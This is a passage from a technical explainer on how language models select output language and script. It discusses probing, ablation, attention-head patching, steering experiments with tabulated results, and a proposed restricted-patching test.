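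For language requests, the researcher should train new probes at the edited layer and at several later ones. If their accuracy is at chance immediately after the edit but recovers two layers later, attention has probably copied the request again from earlier tokens. Editing every prompt position, or several layers at once, would test this. Removing a single axis did not fully suppress the original language, especially Spanish, so Srivastav suspects that language information is redundant. The new probes could show where the remaining information is.

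Ablation can also have an effect that the text doesn't show. If the margin in favour of Devanagari falls from 8 to 3, for example, the reply will probably stay in Devanagari. The researcher should therefore report the change in the margin as well as the number of replies that switch.

### Patching attention heads

The effect of patching an activation from a source run into a target run is the resulting change in the script margin:

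effect = *M*(target run with patch) − *M*(target run)

Gurgurov and colleagues used patching to look for attention heads that carry script information. A layer's attention component has several heads, each of which separately gathers information from other positions. They took 50 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in Hindi's usual script and the other in Latin letters, and patched each head of Llama-3.1-8B in turn at the last prompt token.

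Copying activations from Devanagari runs into Latin runs had large effects at a few late-layer heads. Some raised the margin by up to about 2, and an increase of 2 multiplies the odds of Devanagari by about seven. Copying from Latin runs into Devanagari runs had effects of at most about 0.3, and no head stood out. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that a small group of heads promotes non-Latin script, while the tendency to write in Latin letters is spread across the model.

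They then patched or silenced groups of heads while the model answered 70 new prompts:

| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Patch top five heads at the first generated token | 36% | 4% |
| Patch top five heads at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Set top ten heads to zero at every token | 0% | 20% |

Patching five random heads, or the five with the smallest effects, never changed the script. Patching the top two or three usually failed as well. Greedy decoding can turn a gradual change into a sudden one, so the fourth and fifth heads don't necessarily have a special role. If the margin starts at −5 and each head adds 1.2, three heads bring it to −1.4 and five to +1.0, so only the larger group is likely to produce Devanagari.

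Setting the top ten heads to zero left 80% of the Devanagari replies in Devanagari. These heads can switch the script, but the model usually doesn't need them to write in Devanagari, so other heads or the feed-forward networks must provide enough of the same information. Patching five heads from a Latin run had a much larger effect than zeroing ten, probably because patching adds evidence for Latin letters as well as removing evidence for Devanagari.

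### A choice the model makes again at each token

The gap between 36% and 100% suggests that the model doesn't determine the script only once, at the start of the reply. At each new token, its attention heads can read the script of the prompt again, and a patch at one token doesn't change the prompt. In the 36% of cases where a single patch was enough, the first Devanagari token probably made further Devanagari tokens more likely.

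In the remaining 64%, where the patch failed, the model may have produced a Latin first token, or it may have started in Devanagari and then returned to Latin letters. Only the second case would be strong evidence that the model recomputes which script to use as it generates text. Recording the script of the first word would distinguish the two cases.

Results from Lopo and colleagues support the idea that the prompt has a continuing influence. They steered the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B during the prompt, during the reply, or both, with a different strength for each:

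| Where they added the vector | Language confusion score | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 29.4 | 19.8% |
| Prompt only | 65.7 | 66.4% |
| Reply only | 71.4 | 80.5% |
| Prompt and reply | 78.9 | 85.1% |

Steering the prompt alone can affect a whole reply, because every generated token can use the edited prompt states. Steering only the reply kept more lines in the right language, but the word-level pass rate fell from 73.5% to 67.7%. Steering both gave the best results, which is consistent with a model that selects its language at each token using the prompt and the text so far.

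### Input script or output script

In Gurgurov and colleagues' prompt pairs, a question in Devanagari normally gets a reply in Devanagari, and a romanized question gets a romanized reply. The heads may therefore carry the script of the question, which the model then copies, rather than a choice of script for the answer. The researcher could separate these explanations by patching from runs on Devanagari questions that all request romanized answers. The heads carry the requested script if patching moves other replies towards Latin letters, and the input script if it moves them towards Devanagari.

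The same heads, found with Hindi or Arabic, also switched the script in most tests with Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. The activations came from prompts in each of those languages, so the heads seem to handle script in general rather than one particular language. But patching can change the language as well as the script. When a user asked in Marathi for a short story, patching produced one in Hindi, written in Latin letters, which would count as a success if only the script were measured.

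### Separating the output language from the content

Patching can also show whether a hidden state carries the output language, the content of the answer, or both. The source and target prompts have to differ in both respects. Suppose the source prompt asks for "book" in Italian and the target prompt asks for "lemon" in Chinese. After the researcher copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, there are four informative answers:

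| Answer | Information that the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither |
| limone ("lemon" in Italian) | Output language |
| 书 ("book" in Chinese) | Content |
| libro ("book" in Italian) | Both |

Dumas and colleagues' result in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B corresponds to "limone", because the output language changed while the word's meaning stayed the same. In the Gemma model that Qian and Scherrer studied, English as an output language began to transfer one or two layers before the content did. Both results are evidence that the model uses information about the output language held at the last prompt token, and that this information is at least partly separate from the content.

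They don't show that the model uses the particular direction a probe has found, because patching a hidden state replaces all its coordinates. Restricting the patch to the probe's direction would test this:

*h*′ = *h* + ((*h*ₛ − *h*) · *d*)*d*

Here *h*ₛ is the hidden state from the source run. The edit replaces the target state's component along the direction with the source's and leaves the rest of the target state unchanged. Unlike steering, it doesn't require choosing a strength, because the size of the change comes from a real prompt.

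Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction. Suppose requests for Hindi and English differ by only 0.1 along some direction, and each unit along it adds 1 to the margin. If switching languages requires a change of 5, steering by 6 units will succeed. In normal use, the direction contributes only 0.1 to the margin, so the model must rely on something else for the rest. Restricted patching would reveal this because it would change the margin by only 0.1.

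The grid of inputs and requests provides suitable pairs of source and target prompts. Each pair should contain the same question in the same language and differ only in the request, so that the patch cannot transfer the input language. If the restricted patch switches the reply as often as a patch of the whole hidden state, the direction carries most of what the model uses from that layer and position. If only the full patch works, the useful information lies in other directions, and the researcher can look for them by adding the next probe's direction to the patch. If neither works, the model may be using information about the request from earlier tokens, so the patch should also include the positions of the request.
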